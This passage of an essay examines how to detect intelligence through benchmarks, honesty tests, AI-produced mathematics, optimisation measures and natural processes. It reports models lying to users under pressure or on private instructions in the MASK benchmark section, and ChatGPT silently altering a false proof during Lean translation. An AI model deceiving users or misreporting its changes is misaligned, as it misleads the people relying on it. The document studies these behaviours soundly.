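Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in early 2025, is a much harder benchmark. Specialists in many academic subjects wrote its questions, and the organisers removed those that leading models could answer. A score of 13.4% on the questions without images was good at the time, but by September 2026 the highest score was 61.4%.

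The organisers were partly responsible for the low early scores, but they did not cause the rise, since they did not make the exam easier as the models improved. Hardly any human expert could answer most of the questions, because few people know much about more than one or two of the subjects. A model that scores 61.4% therefore has unusual range, a quality Descartes thought machines would lack.

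The questions cover a range of subjects more than a range of tasks, since each is self-contained and has a short answer that a marker can check. The score also doesn't show whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or recalled an obscure fact that only specialists know.

### Why models guess

A model that doesn't know an answer often makes one up and states it as confidently as anything else. People call such falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models do this because both their training and the marking of their answers reward guessing.

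Kalai and colleagues compare pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text, with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. If a model cannot learn from its training text to sort statements of a certain kind correctly, it will also produce false statements of that kind. Models seldom make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but a model that has not memorised a minor official's birthday has no way to tell the right date from the others.

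*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper with a similar conclusion, sets a minimum rate of hallucination for models that predict text well, even when their training conditions are ideal. For example, a model that has no information about when the official was born might give each of 365 dates the same probability. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the model has to print something, so it picks a date at random, and the sentence is false 364 times out of 365.

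A forecaster in the same position would report the probabilities and say nothing false. Developers can train a chatbot to do something similar by saying that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way most benchmarks mark answers discourages this.

Suppose that two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first guesses and gets 10 right, while the second responds "I don't know" every time. If a correct answer earns a point and any other response earns nothing, the first model scores 70 and the second scores 60, although the first has made 30 false claims and the second has made none. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the first model's score drops to 40, while the second's stays at 60.

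More generally, if a wrong answer costs *c* points, a model with probability *p* of being right gains on average by answering only if

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. With a one-point penalty, guessing helps only when that chance is above 50%, and with a three-point penalty, only when it is above 75%. Under F1, the threshold is half the model's score, so a model with an F1 of 55% can raise it by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above about 28%.

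Kalai and colleagues therefore want researchers to change how they mark the benchmarks that already dominate the leaderboards, instead of adding new tests for hallucination. The arithmetic shows that the usual marking rewards guessing, but not how much of the hallucination it causes. To find out, developers would have to train otherwise identical models under different marking schemes and compare them.

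An observer can learn more from wrong answers by announcing the penalty for them before asking the questions. A wrong answer given when there was no penalty for guessing shows only that the model lacked the right answer. If the model was told that wrong answers would be penalised, a wrong answer also suggests that it can't detect when it lacks the right one.

### Accuracy and honesty

A model may also know the truth and say something else. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) complain that many tests of honesty actually measure accuracy. To separate the two, they ask each model about a fact neutrally and treat its answer as what it believes. They also give it a prompt that pressures it to lie. They count a statement made under pressure as dishonest if it contradicts the neutral answer, whether or not the statement is true.

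Suppose that a certain sleeping pill causes headaches, and that a model has the job of selling it. There are four possible results:

| Neutral answer | Answer to a customer | Is the belief accurate? | Is the model honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes headaches | It causes headaches | Yes | Yes |
| It causes headaches | It doesn't | Yes | No |
| It doesn't | It doesn't | No | Yes |
| It doesn't | It causes headaches | No | No |

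The last model tried to deceive customers but was mistaken about the facts, so what it told them was true. An observer who checked only those statements would mark it as truthful.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as having more than 1,500 examples in six categories. Some examples give the model a reason to misreport a well-known fact. In others, the model receives private instructions that supply the facts and encourage it to contradict them when answering the user. The remaining categories test whether the model will stand by a falsehood it has already told, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation on request.

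Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Most leading models of early 2025 did well on truthfulness benchmarks but had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. Simple changes to a model's internal activity while it was running made it more honest.

Some of these lies may not be assertions, since a model that continues somebody's draft may be doing much the same thing as an actor reciting lines. The evidence of dishonesty is stronger when a user sincerely asks a question and the model, following private instructions, misleads them.

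The method also assumes that a model's neutral answers express its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder's experiments give this some support, since the probabilities that capable models stated predicted their decisions well. But a model that gives the same false answer to both questions will look honest but ignorant, even if it answered falsely because it recognised the neutral question as part of a test.

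Someone testing an AI system for intelligence should score its neutral answers. If the system calls a pill harmless when selling it but lists the side effects otherwise, it has shown that it knows about them.

### Questions a model has already seen

A model's training text may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it weakens a test by making it easier for unintelligent systems to pass. Suppose 40 of 100 questions have leaked, and a model would otherwise get 30% right. It can recite the 40 leaked answers and will get about 18 of the other 60, so it scores about 58%.

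The usual defence is to keep the problems secret. FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level mathematics by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, and its problems can take an expert hours or days. Epoch has published only 12 of the original 350, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). But OpenAI, whose models are tested on the benchmark, paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of it. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on the problems.

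Even when a problem is listed as unsolved, an AI system may find its answer in published work. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, objected that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful search of the literature and found solutions in papers Bloom had missed, but it hadn't solved the problems itself.

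A model can also reuse part of an argument it has read. In 2026 OpenAI said that there had been no progress for at least a decade on the main results its model Astra had addressed. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results contained ideas from recent papers without proper citation. This makes it harder to tell how much of the thinking was the model's, though the results still have value, since mathematicians build on earlier work all the time.

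Epoch AI has since built a benchmark from Erdős problems to make such claims more rigorous. Bloom's site lists 1,217 problems, of which 652 are unsolved as far as anyone knows.

### Questions nobody can answer yet

Metaculus (2026), an online forecasting platform, runs a benchmark called FutureEval, in which AI systems give probabilities for future events in science, technology, health, geopolitics and other fields. One reason it gives for the benchmark is that no model can have already read the answer to a question about, for example, next month's election. Once the outcomes are known, FutureEval scores the forecasts and compares them with people's. Under such scoring, as in the game with eight boxes, systems do better by reporting their actual confidence.

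In the benchmark's tournaments, developers enter forecasting programs, or bots, and a team of the ten best competes against ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that they did equally well:

| Season | Bot team's score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
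|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as last summer's about 93.5% of the time, so the professionals' lead is no evidence that they are better. But results varied too much from question to question to show that the teams are equal either. The best people were still ahead individually. Professionals took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the previous season.

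AI systems have done even better elsewhere. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems were on a par with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a separate, changing set of questions.

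Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written while the cup was still running, calls such tournament successes "exhibition results" and warns against concluding from them that AI systems equal human forecasters. The writer works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters, so this caution runs against their own interest. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in the market's history, but among so many traders, the best returns are usually due partly to luck.

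Observers also need to know whether they are testing a single language model or a larger system. Many of the best forecasters are systems whose developers combine models from several companies, have them research different parts of a question and debate the answer, and sometimes buy them data that ordinary chatbots can't get. If such a system does well, some of the credit belongs to the people who designed this procedure.

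Developers improve their forecasting bots by testing them on past questions, giving them only the information that was available at the time. However, the underlying model may have learned the outcomes from later text. Only forecasts made before the event rule this out, which is their main advantage.

With those precautions, forecasting comes close to the stricter test of assertions in the previous section, and language models can also explain their reasoning. But nobody cross-examines the forecasters in forecasting tournaments, and every question still requires the same kind of answer.

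### When the answer key is wrong

Errors in a benchmark's answer key make its scores less reliable. In June 2026 Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4, the hardest tier, had started with 50 problems and now had 43. The errors were probably harder to find because outside mathematicians couldn't see most of the questions.

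Errors in a test's answer key limit the score that an accurate system can reach. If the key is wrong on 10 questions out of 100, a system that answers every question correctly scores 90. A system that scores 95 must have matched the key on at least five of the questions where the key is wrong. It may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, but if the answers are long numbers, it is more likely to have been exposed to the key.

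When Epoch launched the hardest tier of its mathematics test in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected problems, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch declared the tier saturated. A saturated test can no longer distinguish between the best systems, and examiners who want harder mathematics then have to ask questions whose answers they don't know.

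### The 722 manuscripts

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Most results took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

By the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. If every proof is right, the model fully solved about 234 of the 4,000 problems, or roughly 6%. That rate is low, but nobody else had solved these problems, and Leech and colleagues call even the looser figure of 372 out of 4,000 "insanely impressive".

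Neither figure is a rate of true answers, because OpenAI published only the attempts it thought had succeeded and not the thousands of others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants it to publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model fails to solve, or whether it can detect its own failures.

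Some of the published claims were wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two borrowed from it. It also revised 14 others, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) and other outlets reported. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, whereas Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found the problems in an internal audit. The withdrawn manuscripts are 0.4% of the total, but that figure includes only errors found in the first day.

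### What a proof checker certifies

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Ordinary papers skip steps that an expert can fill in, but a Lean proof has to spell out every step, and a program checks that each one follows from the axioms and what came before. The check is mechanical, so it doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it. A proof with a sign error like the one that invalidated the three manuscripts would fail this check.

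The program checks the proof of a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement means what they think it means. The Goldbach conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Suppose someone wrote it in Lean but mistakenly defined "prime" to mean "odd". The proof would be easy, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and the program would accept it even though it proved nothing about primes. As with "gorblax", the observer has to get the truth conditions right before the check is useful.

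How hard this is depends on the statement. One of OpenAI's manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that a quantity called the real part is 1/2 for all the zeros that matter. The manuscript claims only that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, but that is far more than anyone had proved before. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake like the one with "odd". When they wrote, though, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the collection as a whole matched the original problems.

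A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true theorem with a false proof. The theorem was that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The false proof claimed that the left side equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative in this range. Both claims are wrong. When x is 0, the left side is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative. The correct factors are (x − 1)² and (x + 1), which are never negative when x ≥ −1. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to turn the false proof into Lean. ChatGPT replaced the false factors with the correct ones without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that the proof had passed would have thought the original argument was sound.

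They found a similar mismatch in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. One step in the paper limits the size of a function using four more derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on) of another function. The nearest step in the Lean proof uses five, so its result is weaker because it assumes more. It also adds up a different series. In another step, the paper and the Lean proof give different limits, and the arguments for them differ.

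Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean proof shows that the theorem is correct but gives no assurance about the paper. They do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

They also argue that, because ordinary mathematical writing is ambiguous, translating it faithfully into Lean is in general harder than predicting whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no program can always do. This result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a particular translation by hand. But it is a reason not to leave the checking to another program and trust the outcome every time.

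The mismatch matters little to an observer who only wants to know whether a system can find true answers to hard questions, because the system produced the Lean proof. It matters more to an examiner judging the system's reasons, because the paper may not contain the reasons the theorem is true.

### What reviewers have concluded

By late November 2026 mathematicians had not agreed on a verdict on the 722 manuscripts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the manuscripts without a Lean proof, which are the majority. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

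The writing slows the reviewers down. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. The writer also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". ChatGPT's answer doesn't settle whether the proof is right, but it shows that one OpenAI model can't be relied on to confirm another's results.

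It is also unclear how much help the model had. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland replies that people should treat this claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. This doubt doesn't affect whether the theorems are true, but they are weaker evidence of the model's intelligence if mathematicians may have steered it towards them.

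Even so, the release is hard to explain as the work of a narrow system. The problems come from most broad areas of mathematics, and Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. Most of the others are general proofs, which are much harder to find by trial and error. The problems all belong to mathematics, but they need different methods, unlike a calculator's sums.

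Larger claims have followed. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of modern physics, is mathematically sound. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it, so almost nobody can yet count the claim as true or false. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* article, adds that researchers have verified the proof, but it does not name them or describe their method.

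Ana Caraiani of Imperial College called that proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. Nearly every human proof relies on such structures too, so this doesn't show that the machine contributed little. She also said that mathematics has never been only about proving results, and that understanding why they hold matters as much.

OpenAI's October collection included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the *Financial Times* that the result had simplified his work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof. In an oral examination, he could ask the model why a step was necessary or what would happen if he changed an assumption, but OpenAI has not released the model, so for now he can only read the proof.

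## Is a reshaped environment a sign of intelligence?

An observer who applies the test of action has to tell changes that took intelligence from changes that did not.

The size of a change to the environment is a poor guide to whether intelligence caused it. The poster in *A Simple Solution to the FAI Problem* objected that ice ages have rearranged the world too, and they are a strong example. During the last one, ice more than three kilometres thick in places covered much of North America and northern Europe. It gouged out the basins of the Great Lakes, carried boulders hundreds of kilometres and locked up so much water that the sea fell by about 120 metres. Few human projects have changed the world as much.

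The commenter replied that a rearrangement is very strong evidence of intelligence if it maximises a simple utility function. If something turned every hillside on a planet into paperclips, the planet would score extremely well on "number of paperclips". It is hard to name an equally simple quantity that an ice age maximises.

But some mindless processes do maximise or minimise a simple quantity. Water runs downhill until it can get no lower, and a soap bubble encloses its air within the smallest possible surface. So the observer also needs to know how surprising an outcome is and what would have happened without any intelligence.

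### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to measure the surprise. The observer ranks all the possible outcomes by the preferences of the process under study, then works out what share of them are at least as good as the one it reached:

optimisation power = −log₂ (share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

If only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one reached, the process exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Twenty bits corresponds to about one in a million. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the result has 2 bits.

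Suppose someone puts ten books in alphabetical order. Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 orders and only one is fully alphabetical, so this result has about 21.8 bits. If two of the books are swapped, and the observer ranks orders by how many books are out of place, 45 orders have exactly two books out of place and one has none. That makes 46 orders at least this good, so the result has −log₂ (46 ÷ 3,628,800), or about 16.3 bits.

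The same reasoning applies to a car. Almost any other arrangement of a Toyota Corolla's atoms would not be a vehicle, and mixing up the parts of its air conditioner would nearly always break it. Better cars are possible, so Yudkowsky calls the Corolla optimised but not optimal.

He distinguished these bits from intelligence, which his follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Efficient" means using little time and material, and "cross-domain" means succeeding at many kinds of problem. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that without the efficiency requirement, the best method would usually be to try every possibility in turn.

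A commenter on the follow-up post compared two tasks to show that an outcome with more bits can take less intelligence to produce. The first is to print ten million binary digits that are all the same, and the second is to print ten million that make a pleasant song when played as a music file. Only two strings satisfy the first task, so success at it has 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings satisfy the second, so success at it has fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code can do the first, while the second is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people see the shortcut at once, and that it would be harder than the song for a process that tried strings blindly and learned only whether each had passed. That is a fair defence of the measure, but it also means that an observer can't infer intelligence from the number of bits.

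Wealth and luck cause a similar problem. Another commenter imagined a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now achieve far more of what he wants than Einstein could, but he is no cleverer than before.

### Choosing the target first

Suppose a landslide leaves 20 boulders in a line across a valley. They could have landed in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, so this exact order was extremely improbable. An observer who decides afterwards that something wanted this order can credit the landslide with 61 bits of optimisation power. But the observer could have said the same about any other order, so the 61 bits are no evidence of optimisation. They would be strong evidence if the observer had written the order down before the landslide.

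The same trick works with utility functions. For any heap of rubble, someone can define a function that gives one point to that heap and zero to everything else, so the rubble gets the highest possible score. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in a comment on *Optimization*, writing that unless we begin with a narrow range of possible preferences, we might explain any behaviour as optimising some preferences. This is why the commenter on the other thread was right to ask for a *simple* utility function.

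An observer who arrives after the event can't write anything down beforehand, so *Measuring Optimization Power* measures the length of the description instead. Suppose 30 coin tosses give a random-looking series of heads and tails. Reporting the series takes 30 bits, one for each toss. Saying that a mind wanted the series doesn't shorten the report, because it still has to specify what the mind wanted. If all 30 tosses were heads, "a mind wanted heads" would be much shorter than a list of the tosses. But "the coin always lands heads" is just as short and doesn't mention a mind. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that there be no better description that doesn't involve a goal.

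To estimate this correction, suppose 1,000 patterns, such as all heads or strict alternation, are simple enough that the observer would have found any of them remarkable. The chance that 30 fair tosses will match at least one of them is at most 1,000 ÷ 2³⁰, or about one in a million. All heads is therefore worth about 20 bits of surprise rather than 30, because the observer chose the pattern after seeing the tosses.

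### Improbable compared with what?

On Chesil Beach, in the south of England, the sea has sorted the pebbles by size, from about the size of peas at one end to the size of fists at the other, nearly 30 kilometres away. Smallest to largest is a simple order that anybody might have written down in advance, and pebbles scattered at random would practically never end up in it.

To detect intelligence, an observer should score the beach by how rarely waves and currents would leave one like it. The beach then gets a very low score, although it would get an enormous one if every arrangement of the pebbles were counted as equally probable. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* similarly measures a result against the chance of doing at least as well by default, when the agent does nothing or takes some standard action.

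Working out this default chance can be very hard. *How to measure optimisation power* says that describing a result by how many "random tries" it would take is not fully rigorous, because this doesn't define a random try. A commenter on the later review called finding the default "the entire problem". For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so whether it counts as an achievement depends on the setting.

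The principle of least action is an extreme case from physics. It says, roughly, that moving bodies follow the path along which a quantity called the action is smallest. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* asked whether this makes the principle infinitely intelligent, since planets always follow a better path than he could find. Their paths are extremely good compared with random ones, but they score zero when the baseline is the laws of motion, because they are exactly the paths those laws predict.

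Even with a good baseline, the bits measure only how improbable such a good outcome is without an optimiser. A likelihood ratio also requires the probability of that outcome with one. Another commenter supposed that any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits. An outcome of only 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though just 1 in 1,024 random outcomes would be as good. Similarly, if an anonymous chess player is rumoured to be the world champion, moves that are merely better than a beginner's are evidence against the rumour.

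### A machine of unknown purpose

So far the observer has had some idea of what the process might prefer. Yudkowsky thought people could recognise the work of aliens without knowing their final goals. His example was alien cables that carry large currents and turn out to be flexible superconductors, which lose no energy as heat. They move electricity extremely well, whatever the aliens use it for.

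In November 2008 he returned to this idea and imagined landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming chrome machine, with cables running through it and dozens of whirring gears that mesh perfectly. He doesn't know what the machine does, but he feels sure that an intelligence was behind it.

He explains this by noting that very different projects share many subproblems. Someone who generates mechanical force in one place and needs it in another can use gears, whether the force is for grinding corn or launching missiles. Most random toothed shapes would jam or fly apart if they turned against each other, so gears that mesh are a rare success at a recognisable task. Metal keeps its shape, which helps in any machine that has to keep working. The observer can therefore rank the parts by how well they do these jobs, without being able to rank the whole machine.

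One commenter objected that this is still a guess about purpose. A bomb is meant to fly apart, so if the aliens wanted their gears to burst, gears that held together would be badly made. That is true, but the guess can be modest. An observer who guesses that the parts transmit force assumes much less than one who guesses that the machine grinds corn, and can check the guess by watching the parts turn.

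The inference also depends on the aliens having orderly goals. If their goals changed completely from moment to moment, a durable machine would be useless to them. And if an observer thought every goal equally likely, including the goal of having a clump of dirt lie exactly where it lies, the machine would be no better evidence of a mind than the dirt. Yudkowsky accepts this and assumes that goals stay much the same over time and from place to place. If aliens keep making cheesecakes, we conclude that they like cheesecake. The assumption excludes few minds that an observer could have detected, since a mind with completely disorderly goals would act just like something with no goals.

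### Paley's watch and natural selection

Several commenters thought this argument worryingly similar to one by William Paley, an English clergyman. In *Natural Theology* (1802), Paley imagined finding a watch on a heath. The watch could tell the time only because its parts had the right shapes and positions, so he concluded that it must have had a maker. He argued that eyes and other organs are just as well fitted to their purposes, so living things must have had a maker too.

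Paley was right that eyes are too well arranged to have arisen by pure chance, but wrong to conclude that only a designer could have made them. *Optimization* describes a similar mistake in creationists who say that atoms shaken in a box would never form a rabbit. That is true, but rabbits came from natural selection, which keeps useful accidents and builds on them over billions of years.

A combination lock shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the lock has 20 dials with ten digits each. Someone who spins all the dials at random will need about 10²⁰ tries on average to open it. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, someone who guesses at one dial until it clicks, then moves to the next, will need only about 200. The result has the same 66 bits either way, and neither method requires any understanding of locks. Natural selection is more like the second method, though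 it has no final combination to reach, and a change usually spreads only if it is useful as soon as it appears.

Natural selection has even produced gears. Young planthoppers of the genus *Issus*, small jumping insects, have a row of teeth at the top of each hind leg. The two rows mesh, which makes both legs kick at the same moment. So finding meshed gears would not prove that a mind had made them.

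Gears are therefore good evidence of some optimising process, but they aren't enough to show that the process was intelligent. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because it uses vastly more time and material than engineers do. An observer who can watch the work can use this distinction, but a finished gear doesn't reveal how long it took to develop. The material may give a better clue. No known organism smelts metal inside its body, where the heat required would kill it, so chrome gears suggest engineers more strongly than gears of shell or horn.

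### Builders that do not plan

Animals also reshape their surroundings. Bees store honey in hexagonal cells that use very little wax, presumably without having compared hexagons with other shapes, and the combs in different hives are much alike. One commenter imagined alien "bees" that assemble metal machines by instinct, and suggested that their machines would all be rather similar. An observer who finds several machines could therefore check whether their designs vary with circumstances, as human bridges vary with the river, the traffic and the materials at hand.

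The observer can also give the builder a problem that its ancestors never met. The Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson played the sound of running water to captive beavers through a loudspeaker. They piled material on the loudspeaker, although no water was escaping. In a stream, the same habit makes beavers very good at mending leaks, so someone who had only seen their dams might think they know what a dam is for. The experiment shows that a well-made dam is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, though it doesn't show that beavers have no intelligence.

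*A Discussion to Qualify Intelligence* (Greer, 2026) reports that some researchers don't count the hard-wired behaviour of insect colonies as truly intelligent, because they think intelligence requires the individual to adapt. Greer himself treats such behaviour as a lower level of intelligence. He defines a thing as intelligent if it behaves correctly for the kind of thing it is, so even a rock that sinks in a lake may have a very small amount. A definition this broad doesn't help an observer find general intelligence. The stricter view does, because it directs attention to what an individual does when its usual methods fail.

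### Recovering from disturbance

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) makes the response to disturbance part of the definition of optimisation. Flint defines an optimising system as a physical process in which part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target states, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. Flint does not separate the thing that optimises from the thing it works on, so if a child is building a tower, the system includes the child and the bricks.

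This definition deals well with the ice-age objection. If someone had moved a boulder a kilometre sideways while the ice was carrying it, the ice would have dropped it somewhere else, and nothing would have brought it back to where it would otherwise have landed. The boulders' resting places were results of the process but not targets. The child, however, puts a brick back if someone moves it.

The observer also doesn't have to guess the system's preferences beforehand, because the target is whatever state the system keeps returning to. But the observer does have to see the system working. Paley's watch would not replace a gear that fell out, so by itself it is not an optimising system, though a watchmaker together with a bench full of parts is one. An observer who finds only the watch has to rely on how improbable the watch is.

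A house with a thermostat set to 20 °C warms to that temperature whether it starts at 10 °C or 15 °C, and it does so again after someone leaves the door open for a while. The house therefore meets the definition, but only within limits. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off and the house gets cold.

A termite colony can recover from many more kinds of damage than a thermostat can, but its target is always much the same sort of mound. A single pair of termites can start a colony that builds a mound several metres high, and when something breaks the wall, workers carry soil to the hole and close it. The workers need no architect, since each one responds to conditions close by.

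For evolution, the answer depends on what the observer counts as the target. Dolphins and extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs descended from very different land animals, yet both acquired the streamlined shape of a fish. So evolution does move the bodies of fast swimmers towards a small set of states from distant starting points. But it doesn't move life as a whole towards any such target. After an asteroid wiped out the large dinosaurs, mammals spread into many of their habitats, and large dinosaurs did not evolve again.

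Evolution can also move in cycles. Among side-blotched lizards in California, males with orange throats tend to outcompete blue-throated males for mates, blue-throated males outcompete yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males outcompete orange-throated ones. Each type becomes common in turn. According to *Optimization*, we can't interpret a process that goes through such a cycle as optimising, because no consistent ranking puts each winner above the loser.

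Evolution is still the most serious of these counterexamples because it has breadth as well as power, having produced wings, eyes, poisons and immune systems. In reply to a commenter, Yudkowsky said that working across many domains is part of what distinguishes both natural selection and human intelligence from the narrow AI programs of 2008. So an observer can't identify intelligence by the variety of the results alone. The time taken to deal with a new problem also matters. A person can respond to a colder climate by making a coat, but a population may need thousands of generations to evolve an adaptation to it.

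A thermostat satisfies Flint's definition of optimisation, and so does a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. That is no fault in a definition of optimisation, but it means that robustness is not sufficient for intelligence. One critic wanted to add learning, because an agent can steer many different environments without knowing in advance which one it will be in. Another reader proposed measuring how general a system's intelligence is by the number and diversity of tasks it can do, and how well it does them. Both additions exclude the thermostat, and the second is close to Descartes's test of range.

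Researchers have not settled on a definition of optimisation. *Defining optimization*, by a group that treats this as one of its core problems, says that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it", and that even an exact definition might not let anyone tell in practice whether a particular system is optimising.

### Does the weather have a mind?

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* that nothing abstract separates intelligence from other complicated natural processes. He imagines a spacecraft that finds a planet with swirling patterns like Jupiter's Great Red Spot. The spacecraft sends a probe, the pattern changes slightly, and the spacecraft sends another probe in response. Most people would call this physics, not a conversation, but if the spacecraft came to Earth and exchanged signals with a mobile phone mast, that would be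 a physical process too.

Wolfram concludes that the weather is an intelligence, though one alien to us. His reason is the Principle of Computational Equivalence, his claim that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other, including a human brain. He bases the principle on his study of simple programs, many of which behave in very complicated ways.

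If the principle, which is a conjecture, is true, an observer could not tell whether a system is intelligent from the complexity of its behaviour alone, because storms and brains would be equally complex. Like the rubble discussed earlier, a heap of mud would take an enormous description to reproduce grain by grain, but it is no evidence of a mind. A salt crystal with twelve identical five-sided faces can be described in one sentence, yet it would be excellent evidence that somebody had cut it, because salt naturally grows in cubes.

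Wolfram admits that there is no obvious way to attribute purposes and intentions to the weather, and he takes this to show how distant its intelligence is from ours. But a storm only performs whatever computation follows from its physics, and being able to compute is not the same as being able to solve problems. Wolfram suggests that people might use a storm to charge a battery or solve equations, but they would have to choose the problem and arrange the equipment so that the storm's behaviour gave the answer. A person who meets an unfamiliar problem can do this arranging without help. Even if brain and storm are equally sophisticated as computers, an observer can look for this difference by changing the problem.

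### The canals of Mars

In 1877 the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported a network of dark lines on Mars. He called them *canali*, which can mean channels or canals, and many English speakers took him to mean canals. From the 1890s the American astronomer Percival Lowell argued that Martians had dug the canals to carry meltwater from the poles across a drying planet.

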